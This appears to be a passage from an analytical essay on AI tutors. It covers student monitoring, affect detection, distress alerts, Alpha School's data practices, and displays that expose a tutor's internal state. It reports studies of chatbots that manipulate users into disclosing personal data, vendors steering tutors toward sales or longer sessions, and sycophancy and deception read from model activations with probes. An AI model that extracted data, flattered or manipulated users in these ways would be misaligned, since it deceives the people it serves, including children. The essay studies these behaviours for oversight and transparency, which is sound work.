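| Chat | The student's answers and reasoning | A lasting file of remarks about family, health or friends |
| Timing | Whether the student is stuck or idle | A record of when the student is awake, at home or alone |
| Keyboard and mouse | Changes to the answer | Every key pressed, including private messages |
| Voice | The words, in spoken exercises | Tone of voice, and other people talking in the room |
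| Webcam | A picture of written work, when the student chooses to send one | Continuous video of the student's face and surroundings |

What a tutor needs to record depends on the subject. A tutor that teaches pronunciation has to listen closely to the student's voice, and one that helps a child read aloud needs the microphone for most of the lesson. A fractions tutor doesn't need the microphone, though it may well run on the same laptop with the same permissions.

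Continuous screen recording can show whether a student who got a sum wrong misread it, guessed or followed a faulty rule. The tutor could often find this out by asking the student to explain the steps, which is also good teaching and requires storing much less data.

### From a pause to a feeling

When a student spends 90 seconds on a sum that usually takes her 30, she may be confused, bored or distracted. An affect detector records measurements such as the length of her pause compared with her usual one, the length of her last answer and the number of hints she has had. A statistical model, trained on examples that people labelled by hand, then estimates the probability of each emotion, perhaps 50% for confusion, 30% for boredom and 20% for frustration. The tutor uses these estimates to choose what to do next.

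The hand-made labels are unreliable. In the 2000s, the researchers behind AutoTutor filmed students using it, then asked each student, a fellow student and two trained judges to watch the recording and name the student's emotion at regular intervals. The students and their peers agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and even the trained judges agreed only moderately with each other, so nobody could be sure which labels were correct.

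In 2008, the group's software used cues from the conversation alone to distinguish between boredom, confusion, frustration and "flow" (absorbed concentration). Its best accuracy was 54%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers added a neutral state, which any real lesson would need, accuracy fell to 42%, compared with 20% for guessing.

The detection was still accurate enough to be of some use. In a later experiment with college students, a version of AutoTutor responded supportively when it detected boredom, confusion or frustration. Students who began with little knowledge of the subject learned more with this version than with the ordinary one, mainly in their second session, but the supportive responses didn't help students who already knew more.

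A poor detector can be good enough for teaching because its mistakes do little harm. Suppose that failing to help a frustrated student is three times as bad as offering an unwanted hint. If p is the probability that she is frustrated, the tutor should offer the hint when 3p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 25%. More generally, if a missed case is k times as bad as an unnecessary response, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). The tutor could also ask whether she would like a hint. Her reply is usually better evidence than a pause, and she chooses what to reveal.

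Tutors built on language models don't need a separate emotion detector. A model that receives "I'll only get it wrong" can respond to the worry and the mathematics in the same sentence. This makes affect inference easier to build but no easier to inspect. Some developers are also trying to distinguish more states. The review of children's chatbots included a system that distinguished more than 23, whereas AutoTutor had trouble with five. Tracking more states doesn't make a system more accurate, and it creates many more ways to misclassify a student.

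Webcam footage is less reliable evidence, and EU law mostly bars schools from using it to infer emotions. A student who looks away from the screen may have lost interest, or may be doing the sum in her head.

Systems for young children must also cope with unclear speech. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a 2026 study in which researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. Gabbo is a soft toy that talks using generative AI. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad", the toy misheard, described itself as a happy little bot and proposed to keep the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy reminded the child to follow the guidelines. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's.

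The first of these mistakes began when the software failed to pick up the spoken word "sad", so it couldn't respond to the sadness. A test on typed messages would have missed this problem. The second mistake looks more like a safety rule that was triggered at the wrong moment, though that is a guess.

The study was deliberately small so that the researchers could watch closely, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. It also looked at a toy for under-fives, not a tutor, but pupils who are too young to type will have to talk to their tutors too. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of an adult, and get comfort from neither. A log of moods could make this worse. If Gabbo had kept one for parents, it might have recorded the sad child's conversation as cheerful.

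### Getting students to tell

Students reveal more through what they say than through a pause or a frown, and the tutor's manner affects how freely they speak. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much the manner of asking matters. They randomly assigned 502 adults (average age 37) to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of three language models with one of four ways of behaving. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and learned only afterwards that the study was about personal information.

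| Chatbot | Behaviour | Personal data disclosed | Share of 40 confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Had no instruction to ask for personal data | Least | 7.5% |
| Direct | Asked openly in every reply | Most | 40% |
| Helpful | Dealt with the user's request, then asked | Most, with no significant difference from direct | 42.5% |
| Sympathetic | Also offered empathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality | More than ordinary, less than the other two | 10% |

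All three chatbots designed to collect data collected significantly more of it than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of their users disclosed something personal, while only 24% of people did so on an optional form that offered a more personalised chat.

The sympathetic chatbot collected less personal information than the direct one, but its users saw less privacy risk than users of the direct and helpful versions did. It asked for personal details about as often as those versions, so fewer requests don't explain the difference in perceived risk. Users also trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and seldom reported giving it false information. One participant felt "comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns".

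Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the most effective, which is fair if the collector wants true answers without raising suspicion. They measure quantity fairly crudely, counting an age and an illness as one item each and apparently including invented answers, so the direct approach's lead may be smaller than it looks. People mostly gave details such as their age, hobbies and country, and disclosed health conditions or income less often.

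The trial did not involve children or tutors, and each participant had one short conversation. A tutor would have advantages over these chatbots, because it would have months to ask personal questions and teaching reasons for asking them. For example, it could ask what a student does at weekends in order to put football into a word problem. Some students also felt less pressure with the supposed AI in the experiment that labelled the same tutor "human" or "AI". However, lessons have a subject, and repeated questions about home during long division would soon seem odd.

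A tutor's warmth may help students learn, but the tutor seldom needs to store the personal details they share in response. It can reply kindly to a student who mentions a quarrel at home without keeping a record of it. It also doesn't have to pry to be trusted. In the trial, participants trusted the ordinary chatbot as much as the sympathetic one, and in most conversations the ordinary one rarely asked for anything personal.

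### What the software keeps

When the student with the 90-second pause finishes her sum, the software can store its guess about her mood or discard it. An estimate of skill stays useful until new answers replace it, but a guess about mood is useful for only a few minutes, after which the tutor can make a new one. Most lessons don't need the guess kept overnight, and keeping it for a year turns a guess about one moment into a description of a person. The record won't include her brother and his shoes. If the software stores only the most likely label, "confused", it also loses the 50% probability, and the label starts to look like a fact.

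A stored label can also keep the tutor from collecting evidence against it. If the tutor's instructions include the note "gives up easily" before every lesson, and the tutor responds by setting easier problems, the student gets few chances to persist with a hard one. The log may then contain nothing that contradicts the note, and the student can't object to it if she never sees it.

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, argue that students who feel constantly recorded may avoid experimenting, taking intellectual risks and making mistakes. A tutor uses mistakes to find out what a student misunderstands, so if they are right, heavy recording would spoil some of the data it is meant to collect. The paper draws on earlier literature about surveillance and learning and includes no experiment. A school could run one by telling half its classes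 that teachers will read their tutoring logs and the other half that nobody will, keeping both promises, and comparing how many hard problems each half attempts.

Favero and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 4,000 university students in 16 countries, in which 61% worried about data privacy.

Teachers need only a small part of what the software stores. In a class of 30, it helps to know that nine pupils add the denominators when adding fractions and that one has been stuck since Monday. The teacher can confirm the trouble with denominators by looking at an exercise book. Rankings of the same pupils by attention or attitude are harder to check, because an exercise book doesn't show whether a pupil was 62% engaged.

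### Alarms

Some of what students type is urgent. A child who tells an AI tutor late at night that someone is hurting them, or that they want to die, may have told nobody else. If no adult sees the message, the school has given the child something to confide in that can't help. Most parents would expect a human tutor to report such a message, and schools in England already have duties to monitor what pupils do on their systems. This is the strongest argument for monitoring, and anyone proposing that AI tutors never report anything would have to address it.

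According to Newsday, thousands of American schools already use AI to look for such messages. It monitors student accounts and school-issued devices around the clock and alerts staff to possible bullying, self-harm or suicide. The benefit is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert. Education Week (2019) found only a few anecdotal reports of the technologies helping to prevent school violence, often with unclear details, but it also found that they had drawn a lot of attention to student suicide. The software has changed since then, and planned attacks are much rarer than self-harm, so the lack of clear successes against violence is weak evidence of how well today's alerts catch children who are hurting themselves.

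Even a good detector raises many false alarms when what it detects is uncommon. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, 20 of them in distress, and a detector that is right 90% of the time for both distressed and non-distressed students. It would correctly flag 18 of the 20 distressed students and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Of the 116 alerts, 18 would be correct, or about 16%.

A larger share of the same detector's alerts would be right if it were searching for something common. If 300 of the 1,000 students were bored, it would flag 270 of them and 70 others, and 79% of its alerts would be right. A school can therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" about how many alerts to believe, unless it also knows how common the problem is among its own students.

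A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more children in distress. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of untroubled students but found only 60% of those in distress, it would give 12 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, and would miss 8 children instead of 2.

All these figures are for a single round of checks, but software that scans every message checks students all year. If an untroubled student had a 1% chance of a false alert each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of at least one in a 39-week school year would be 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. In practice, the same students would probably be wrongly flagged repeatedly, such as a boy who likes writing horror stories.

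An alert raises the probability that a student is in distress from 2% to 16%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on what the school does next. If missing a child in distress is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary private conversation, the threshold formula for hints gives 1/21, so a conversation is worthwhile when the probability is above about 5%. On that assumption, a counsellor should follow up all 116 alerts, which would take 29 hours at 15 minutes each. A police visit can seriously harm a child who meant nothing by a remark, so it needs much stronger evidence.

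Adults don't always choose the gentler response. Fortune (2025) quotes Jeff Patterson, chief executive of the school monitoring company Gaggle, as saying that a school system had not used his product for its intended purpose, which was to find early warning signs and intervene before problems escalated to law enforcement. Fortune also describes a teenage girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours. A tutor's detector would have the same difficulty with jokes. The girl's lawyer, Shahar Pasch, said that students who think they are chatting privately often don't realise they are under constant surveillance.

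A tutor could reasonably send alerts only about abuse and danger to life, if students know it does so and a trained person reads the message in context before anyone acts on it. Some students will keep quiet once they know. But a student who confides in a tutor she believes is private, and is met by a counsellor the next morning, may not confide in anyone again. Alerts about low mood, poor motivation or hostility to school go well beyond this purpose. They would cover far more students, and failing to send them would do much less harm.

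### Later uses

The National Student Support Accelerator's *Student Data Privacy Guidance* for tutoring programmes explains the limits American privacy law puts on data from children under 13. An organisation may collect personal information only for a stated educational purpose, may keep it only as long as that purpose requires, and may not use it for any other commercial purpose. These limits would be sensible for older students too.

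Rules that limit the use of student data to educational purposes are hard to apply because "educational" can be read broadly. It covers improving the tutor, and arguably also training the next model on students' mistakes. Randolph's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* quotes Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at the American private-school chain Alpha School, who expects developers to train AI models on "all of kids' misconceptions and problems" within five or ten years. Such a model might teach very well, but it would also make children's mistakes part of a commercial product, and removing them later would be difficult.

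Other uses, such as timing sales offers, have no link to teaching. Governments may want the records too. In 2019, Florida lawmakers were pushing for a state database that would combine educational, criminal justice and social-service records with social media data and share the result with law enforcement, Education Week reported. The plan did not mention tutors, but such a database could easily include a tutor's estimates of students' mood and attitude.

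Promising to limit how student data is used later doesn't protect it from theft. A cyberattack on Canvas, a platform that many schools use to run their courses, may have compromised data from millions of students, according to Education Week. Data can also be exposed without an attack. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press investigated school monitoring, a records request inadvertently gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that still included names and other details. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them, Newsday reports. If a tutor deletes its estimate of a student's mood at the end of the lesson, that estimate can't later be stolen or released by mistake.

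### Alpha School

Alpha School has put most of these stages into practice. Its students learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day, while adults called guides motivate them and generally don't teach. In December 2024, the school's *Privacy Policy* described extensive data collection as necessary to the programme and compared the recordings to the "game film" that professional sports teams study. The school may have changed its practices since.

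The policy divides recording on students' computers into "basic" and "extended". Basic recording, which came with the programme, covered the websites and apps a student used, continuous video of the screen, and sound from the computer's own programs. It also tracked keyboard and mouse activity, but only to detect whether the student was idle, and it didn't capture the exact keys. Alpha monitored the screen recordings 24 hours a day so it could lock down computers and notify students when they broke the rules.

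Extended recording added continuous video from the webcam and sound from the microphone. Alpha's system could search these for eye contact, body language, distractions and cheating. The school justified the video by saying that without it the system might not be able to tell academic difficulties from other kinds. Parents could allow this recording at all times, allow it only at school, or refuse it. Alpha called refusal "opting out", which suggests that the camera and microphone were on by default.

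Even if parents refused, other students' laptops could still record their child. Alpha School expected this to happen to every child at school at least some of the time, and it told families and visitors that there was "no expectation of privacy" on the premises.

The school also anticipated collecting other data, including sleep data from a student whose poor sleep affected learning and headband readings from students learning to meditate. Either might help, but sleep, friendships, diet and family life all affect learning, so a school that collects whatever might improve results has no obvious limit on what it collects.

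Alpha's monitoring was built around learning software and did not depend on a human-like persona. Dan Goldhaber, an education researcher who saw Alpha's mathematics teaching in 2025, told Randolph that it resembles established adaptive programs such as IXL. A webcam and a screen recorder work equally well whether a student is filling in a worksheet or talking to a human-like tutor, so removing tutors' human-like traits would not prevent this monitoring.

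The school turned some of its data into daily measures of performance. Parents receive a daily dashboard summary, according to the Dallas Observer, and the privacy policy allowed for leaderboards and rewards. For their CNN investigation, *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson saw documents from the 2023–24 school year in which about half a dozen families at the campus in Brownsville, Texas, questioned the teaching and raised concerns about the anxiety caused by the school's culture and AI-set targets. Some parents said children stayed up late to improve their figures, sometimes to the point of tears. Another Brownsville parent said her three children had thrived there and that later improvements to the apps had helped reduce stress.

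Alpha denied any link between its schools and anxiety. It told Serfaty and colleagues that the Brownsville school had changed so much that its early years no longer represent it. The complaints were about targets and metrics, not cameras, so they are better evidence of how a dashboard can affect children than of how being filmed does. Half a dozen families are also too few to show how common the problem was.

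The security of the videos is also in dispute. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* used leaked documents and former employees' accounts to describe how the school works. Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans* summarises 404 Media's reporting that Alpha kept videos of students in a Google Drive that anyone with the link could open. After the 404 Media reporter gave a radio interview, Alpha responded in a statement published with WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). Alpha said it "strongly disputes" the claims about its technology and privacy practices and is committed to "the highest standards of data protection", but it did not mention the drive.

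It is also unclear who could receive the data. Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* reports that MacKenzie Price, a co-founder, said Alpha shares student data only with parents. Alpha's privacy policy allowed the school to disclose personal data to affiliated companies, vendors, contractors, possible buyers of the business and law enforcement. The policy ruled out selling children's identifiable data or disclosing anything for behavioural targeting of students, but it also warned that outside software in Alpha's products might let advertising partners collect personal data. Alpha may share much less than the policy allowed, and Price may have meant only that Alpha doesn't give data to outsiders for their own purposes. Still, a parent who heard her answer and didn't read the policy would have misunderstood what they had agreed to.

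In September 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune asked Alpha about earlier reports by WIRED and CNN that families had left the school after their children fell behind or became anxious. A spokesperson replied that the reports contained inaccuracies and misleading context, and that Alpha had given WIRED documents that contradicted the magazine's central claims. She did not share the documents, because some of the strongest evidence involved children's mental health and personal records. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders cannot check either account.

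Alpha has grown quickly. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica counted more than 30 in-person and virtual campuses in Texas. The state had accepted most of them into a new programme that uses public money to pay for private schooling. Before admitting a school, officials checked that it operated in Texas, was accredited, had been open for at least two years and gave annual standardised tests, but they did not have to ask what it recorded about students.

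## Showing users the tutor's internal state

Alpha School's dashboard gives parents figures about their child. A screen could also show what the tutor has inferred about the student, what its instructions tell it to achieve, and what is happening inside the language model as it chooses a reply. Murray (2017) made an early case for this in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, arguing that it isn't enough to watch what a system that handles emotions does, because it may be manipulating someone in ways that are hard to see from outside.

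The internal state includes four kinds of information. They come from different parts of the software, and each could reveal a different misuse.

| Information | Where it comes from | What the user might see | Misuse it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student model | Stored estimates and notes | "Expanding brackets: 33%" | Hidden files on mood or home life |
| Instructions and goals | Text and settings from the vendor or school | "Goal: finish unit. Sponsor: none" | Selling, or prolonging sessions |
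| Simulated mood or persona | A variable in the program, if the tutor has one | "Tone: disappointed" | Hurt feelings timed to a goodbye |
| Neural readings | Measurements of activity inside the language model | "Agreeing with the user: high" | Flattery, or assumptions about the student, that nobody wrote down |

A vendor could already display the student model and the instructions, because its software stores them as text or numbers. Many tutors have no mood variable to show. Neural readings require access to the language model's internals, which a company that rents its model from another firm usually lacks.

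### The student model

Tutoring researchers began showing students the tutor's model of them long before language models arrived. They call this an open learner model, which Bodily et al. (2018) define as one that makes the machine's model of the learner available to support learning. The simplest version is a row of bars, one per skill, that fill as the student solves problems.

*Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and sorted the models by what students can do with them. Students can only look at an inspectable model. They can dispute the estimates in a negotiable model and say how confident they are, and they can directly change the entries in an editable one. A persuasive or adaptive model uses its estimates to recommend work and nudge the student. The studies reported gains in motivation,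 persistence and the accuracy of self-assessment, but the review grouped findings by theme and did not pool effect sizes. A persuasive model is a questionable safeguard because it is itself a means of influencing students.

The evidence from schools is mixed. Two classroom experiments with 302 American pupils in grades 7 and 8 tested an open model in a tutor for solving equations. In the smaller one, pupils who could see the model learned more. In the larger one, seeing it made no overall difference, but it helped pupils who also had a say in which problem to do next, plausibly because they could use the skill bars to decide.

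High-school students who had used one tutor for at least three years told researchers that they watched their skill bars closely and that seeing the bars change encouraged them to learn. Their own assessments often differed from the software's. A vendor that wanted longer sessions could exploit this attention by making the bars fill slowly.

*Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) reports a small study of a mathematics platform that recommended exercises to adolescents. The students trusted the platform more when they could both steer the recommendations and see the effect than when they could only steer or do neither. However, few commented on the display, and three distrusted the platform because its exercises seemed repetitive or badly matched to them.

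*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment of them. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) attributes a similar finding to learners doubting their own judgement and expecting the system to support them. They preferred models in which they and the system both had to justify themselves. Requiring justification seems right for skills, where a student who disputes an estimate can solve another problem to show that it is wrong. But if she disputes an estimate of her mood, the tutor should replace it with her answer.

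An open learner model also has to be the one the tutor uses. As Adak and colleagues point out, building a component into a tutor doesn't establish that its output affects the later stages. A language-model tutor could display "Expanding brackets: 33%" and then write its reply from the transcript alone, without using that figure. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models alone fall short as student models for responsible tutoring in schools. A separate, explicit model would also be easier to show to users, though it would still have to select the tutor's next step.

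### Instructions and goals

Instructions are the easiest part to reveal, because they are mostly ordinary sentences that the vendor could publish in full. They may run to several pages, so a panel for families would need a summary covering the goal, any sponsor, whether the tutor makes sales offers, and who receives the data.

But a goal can shape a tutor without appearing in its instructions. For example, a vendor might keep whichever farewell message prolongs sessions the most. To inform users honestly, a panel would therefore also have to show how the vendor chooses between versions of the tutor.

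Naming a commercial interest may not be enough to make people notice its influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with a total of 2,012 participants, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. One condition warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored" throughout. The researchers conclude that such disclosures, borrowed from online shops, are insufficient. They suspect that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. A line reading "Sponsor: a textbook publisher" could fail in the same way if the tutor then gave good-sounding reasons for recommending that publisher's textbook.

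*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People with the interface gave the agent's good intentions an average rating of 3.51, against 5.02 for people without it, a large difference (0.84 standard deviations). They still rated the agent's advice lower after both groups had learned its true incentive. The loss of trust was deserved because this agent did have a hidden incentive. A similar display for a tutor would also have to avoid lowering trust when the tutor was only giving a hint, which can look a lot like a manipulative tactic.

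### A simulated mood

In most language-model tutors, warmth is written into the instructions and shows in the replies, but no number represents the tutor's mood. Some research systems do have one. *Supporting student self-regulation in virtual tutoring through emotionally intelligent cognitive architecture* (Samsonovich and Kitsantas, 2024) presents a Virtual Tutor that combines a language model with an emotional cognitive architecture, a program that represents emotional states explicitly and uses them to choose what to do. The tutor can recognise and express emotion through tone of voice, facial expression, gaze and body language. It is meant to help students regulate their own learning by modelling self-regulation, guiding them and motivating them. The researchers report that a preliminary study gave the approach some support. *Integrating LLMs and self-regulated learning in cognitive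 architectures* (Dolgikh, Khabarov and Samsonovich, 2026) applies it to essay writing.

Samsonovich and Kitsantas developed their architecture for teaching, but it also helps with oversight because its states have names and values that an engineer can log and display. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes a chat interface that does something similar with personality. It plots the user and the assistant as dots on a circle with two axes, agency and communion (roughly, assertiveness and warmth), and draws faint circles where each might move next. With this display, a parent could see a tutor becoming more domineering, and a sales team could see a customer becoming more compliant.

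If a tutor's simulated sadness sits at 0.1 during a lesson, jumps to 0.8 whenever the student types "bye", and drops back when the student returns to work, a display of that value would show a pattern with no teaching reason behind it, even though each sad remark might look innocent alone. The display would not show the same manipulation if the language model wrote a pleading farewell while the value stayed at 0.1, so anyone checking the mood would also have to read the replies.

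### Readings from inside the network

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the conversation from these numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers decode what a person is seeing or thinking from brain scans.

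To build a probe for age, for example, researchers collect conversations with users of known age, record the model's activations and find the weights that best separate children from adults. The activations are a list of thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−2.5), turns this into a probability of about 92% that the user is a child.

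Probes can detect information that does not appear in a model's reply. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a probe separated true statements from false ones using activations from the early to middle layers. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have represented the right one internally. If a tutor endorses a student's mistake, such a probe might distinguish sycophancy from ignorance, which need different fixes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method directly to sycophancy and deception in a small open model.

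*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought probes to ordinary users. Its technology is now mainly of historical interest because its model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, is several generations old. The researchers trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable set of real conversations, so they had language models play the users. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on synthetic conversations not used in training.

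The dashboard showed these guesses beside the chat, with a percentage for each, and let people change them. Nineteen adults, mostly from science or technology backgrounds, used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy for synthetic users. Across all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

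Participants found the controls useful for uncovering bias. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, changed his socioeconomic status to "low", and got an eight-day trip instead. Three got fuller answers by telling the chatbot they were male. The equivalent in a tutor would be a student changing "college" to "some schooling" and getting shorter explanations. Five participants said seeing the chatbot's guesses about them was uncomfortable, and seven raised privacy concerns, including targeted advertising. But one said that if the model of her was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

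Later displays describe the chatbot instead of the user. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had a model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic and to be detached. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers gave a direction for the trait. They then asked 80 adults to design an emotional-support chatbot. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the measured activations showed.

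About half the participants saw the readings as a coloured wheel. They liked it a lot, but they did not revise their chatbots more often than the other participants, end up with different ones, or feel better able to predict bad behaviour. They did report more trust in the chatbot, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13. This is fairly weak evidence, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons and the change in trust during the session did not differ between the groups. If the effect holds up, it is bad news, because a manipulative vendor could use such a display to reassure people without improving their judgement.

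The same team had better results with a display that changed during the conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested it on 246 adults. Just before each reply, the software computed a score for each of six traits:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message and v is the direction for the trait. If v were (3, 4) and a were (6, 3), the score would be (18 + 12)/25, or 1.2, so the activations would extend 1.2 times as far along the trait's direction as v does. The interface rescaled the scores, showed them on a wheel, and flagged whichever trait had moved most.

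After chatting for ten minutes, people rated the chatbot on each trait. The ratings of those who had seen a fixed or changing display were 0.36 standard deviations closer to the average readings, and the changing display helped more than the fixed one. People with no display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but their predictions did not become more accurate.

The display's readings also served as the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a moving display and combine what they see, but it is less clear that they understood the chatbot's behaviour better. One participant found the replies "very kind and empathetic" although the empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, but the display could have been wrong.

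They had checked that the scores rose and fell with the level of a trait that a prompt asked for, and the fit was very good. In a further check, though, messages meant to bring out sycophancy changed the ordinary assistant's sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average, while messages meant to bring out empathy changed its empathy score by 0.66. The model may have resisted flattery, or the sycophancy score may be insensitive. A school would need to know which before relying on the score to catch a tutor that gives way to students.

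### A panel beside a maths tutor

Suppose a panel beside a maths tutor shows "estimated frustration 0.7; goal: finish unit; offer upgrade: on". The first entry comes from the tutor's model of the student, and the other two from the vendor's settings.

A 10-year-old could not do much with this panel. Even an adult might not know whether 0.7 means a 70% chance that the child is frustrated or 70% of the maximum frustration. The child might mistake "offer upgrade: on" for a prize she hasn't won yet. She might also discover that a high number brings easier questions, and sigh into the microphone to raise it. The panel would be more useful to her if it read "The tutor's guess: you're stuck" and had buttons for "right" and "wrong". She could then correct the estimate, but she still couldn't protect herself from the sales offer.

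Her father would understand the last entry at once. If the panel lets him change settings, he can switch the offers off, and if it doesn't, he can complain to the school or the vendor. But he can't see whether the entries are connected. The tutor might make its offers at the end of each unit, or when frustration passes 0.6, because a parent is more likely to buy extra help for a child who is crying over fractions. He could note the figure each time an offer appeared, but three offers in a fortnight would be too few to prove either explanation.

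An auditor with access to the software could test whether the tutor makes more sales offers to frustrated children. She would run the same scripted lesson 200 times with frustration set to 0.2 and 200 times with it set to 0.7, changing nothing else. Suppose the tutor made an offer in 12 of the first set (6%) and 62 of the second (31%). The difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, and she could conclude that the higher frustration setting leads to more offers. She could then switch the offers off and repeat the runs to check whether they stop. To check the 0.7, she could ask real pupils how they felt at moments when the panel showed that figure. If it is a probability, about 70% should say they were frustrated.

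The goal is the hardest entry to check. "Finish unit" may accurately reflect the tutor's instructions even if the vendor keeps whichever version of the tutor keeps students using it longest. To check for this, the auditor needs the vendor's records of its experiments.

So the panel helps the auditor most, but the auditor could have asked for the settings anyway. It still gives families something specific to question and commits the vendor to claims that people can test. A fourth entry, "offers depend on frustration: yes", would help the father more than the other three combined.

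### Notices that "this is an AI"

A far simpler measure is to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but there is little good evidence that this reduces the machine's influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their views.

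Older results vary more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, and another in which disclosure made little difference when the message matched the reader's personality. The second experiment is closer to tutoring, because a tutor may have had a year to learn what works on a student.

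Specific warnings change users' opinions of a system more than they change its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic AI notice had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot. Warnings that it was sycophantic lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on whether its advice swayed people.

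The best result came from a notice about the chatbot's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain who discussed a political issue with a chatbot that was arguing for one side. The researchers varied only the notice and did not tell the chatbot which one each person had seen. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The "Sponsored" labels, by contrast, failed, possibly because they were attached to products, whereas the British notice concerned the whole conversation. For a tutor, that would favour a notice such as "This tutor has instructions to sell you a subscription" over a small tag next to the subscription.

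Attachment may be even harder to shift than opinion. An article on MSUToday (2026) argues that there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent it, since people who feel close to chatbots already know that chatbots aren't human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise doubt that this knowledge stops people from responding to a chatbot as if it had a mind. The opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders could add to isolated people's distress. No trial has settled whether they do. Children's "dual consciousness" about chatbots is another reason to expect little from reminders.

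### Objections to showing more

**The reason a model gives may not be the real one.** A language model asked why it offered an upgrade will give a plausible answer, but Chen and colleagues warn that models are highly unreliable at describing how they reached their output. A panel should therefore take its entries from the program and never ask the model to describe itself. *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* describes a compromise. VERA, a tool for learning ecology, answers questions about itself using an explicit model of its design, which ChatGPT puts into words, so the answers can only be as accurate as that design model. The developers call a first test on 66 questions promising.

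Even a genuine entry may have little effect on the reply. To test this, one can change the entry and see whether the reply changes, as the auditor did with frustration. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on their dashboard, with 30 questions for each attribute. When they altered the model's representation of the user with the probes that best read the user's attributes, the answers changed as expected in 80% to 93% of cases. A second set of probes raised this to 93% to 100%. So a probe can read an attribute accurately without identifying the part of the model's state that most affects the answer.

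**A displayed mood may deepen anthropomorphism.** "Tutor's mood: sad" could make a child feel sorrier for the tutor. Chen and colleagues' dashboard displayed no mood, yet six of the 19 participants remarked that the chatbot's impression of them resembled the way people judge each other. One found this "very reassuring". A label such as "Tone: disappointed (set by the vendor)" might help by showing that somebody chose the mood. This has not been tested with children, so it seems safer to show the setting to parents and auditors and keep it off the child's screen. A vendor that can't explain why its tutor needs to simulate sadness could remove that feature.

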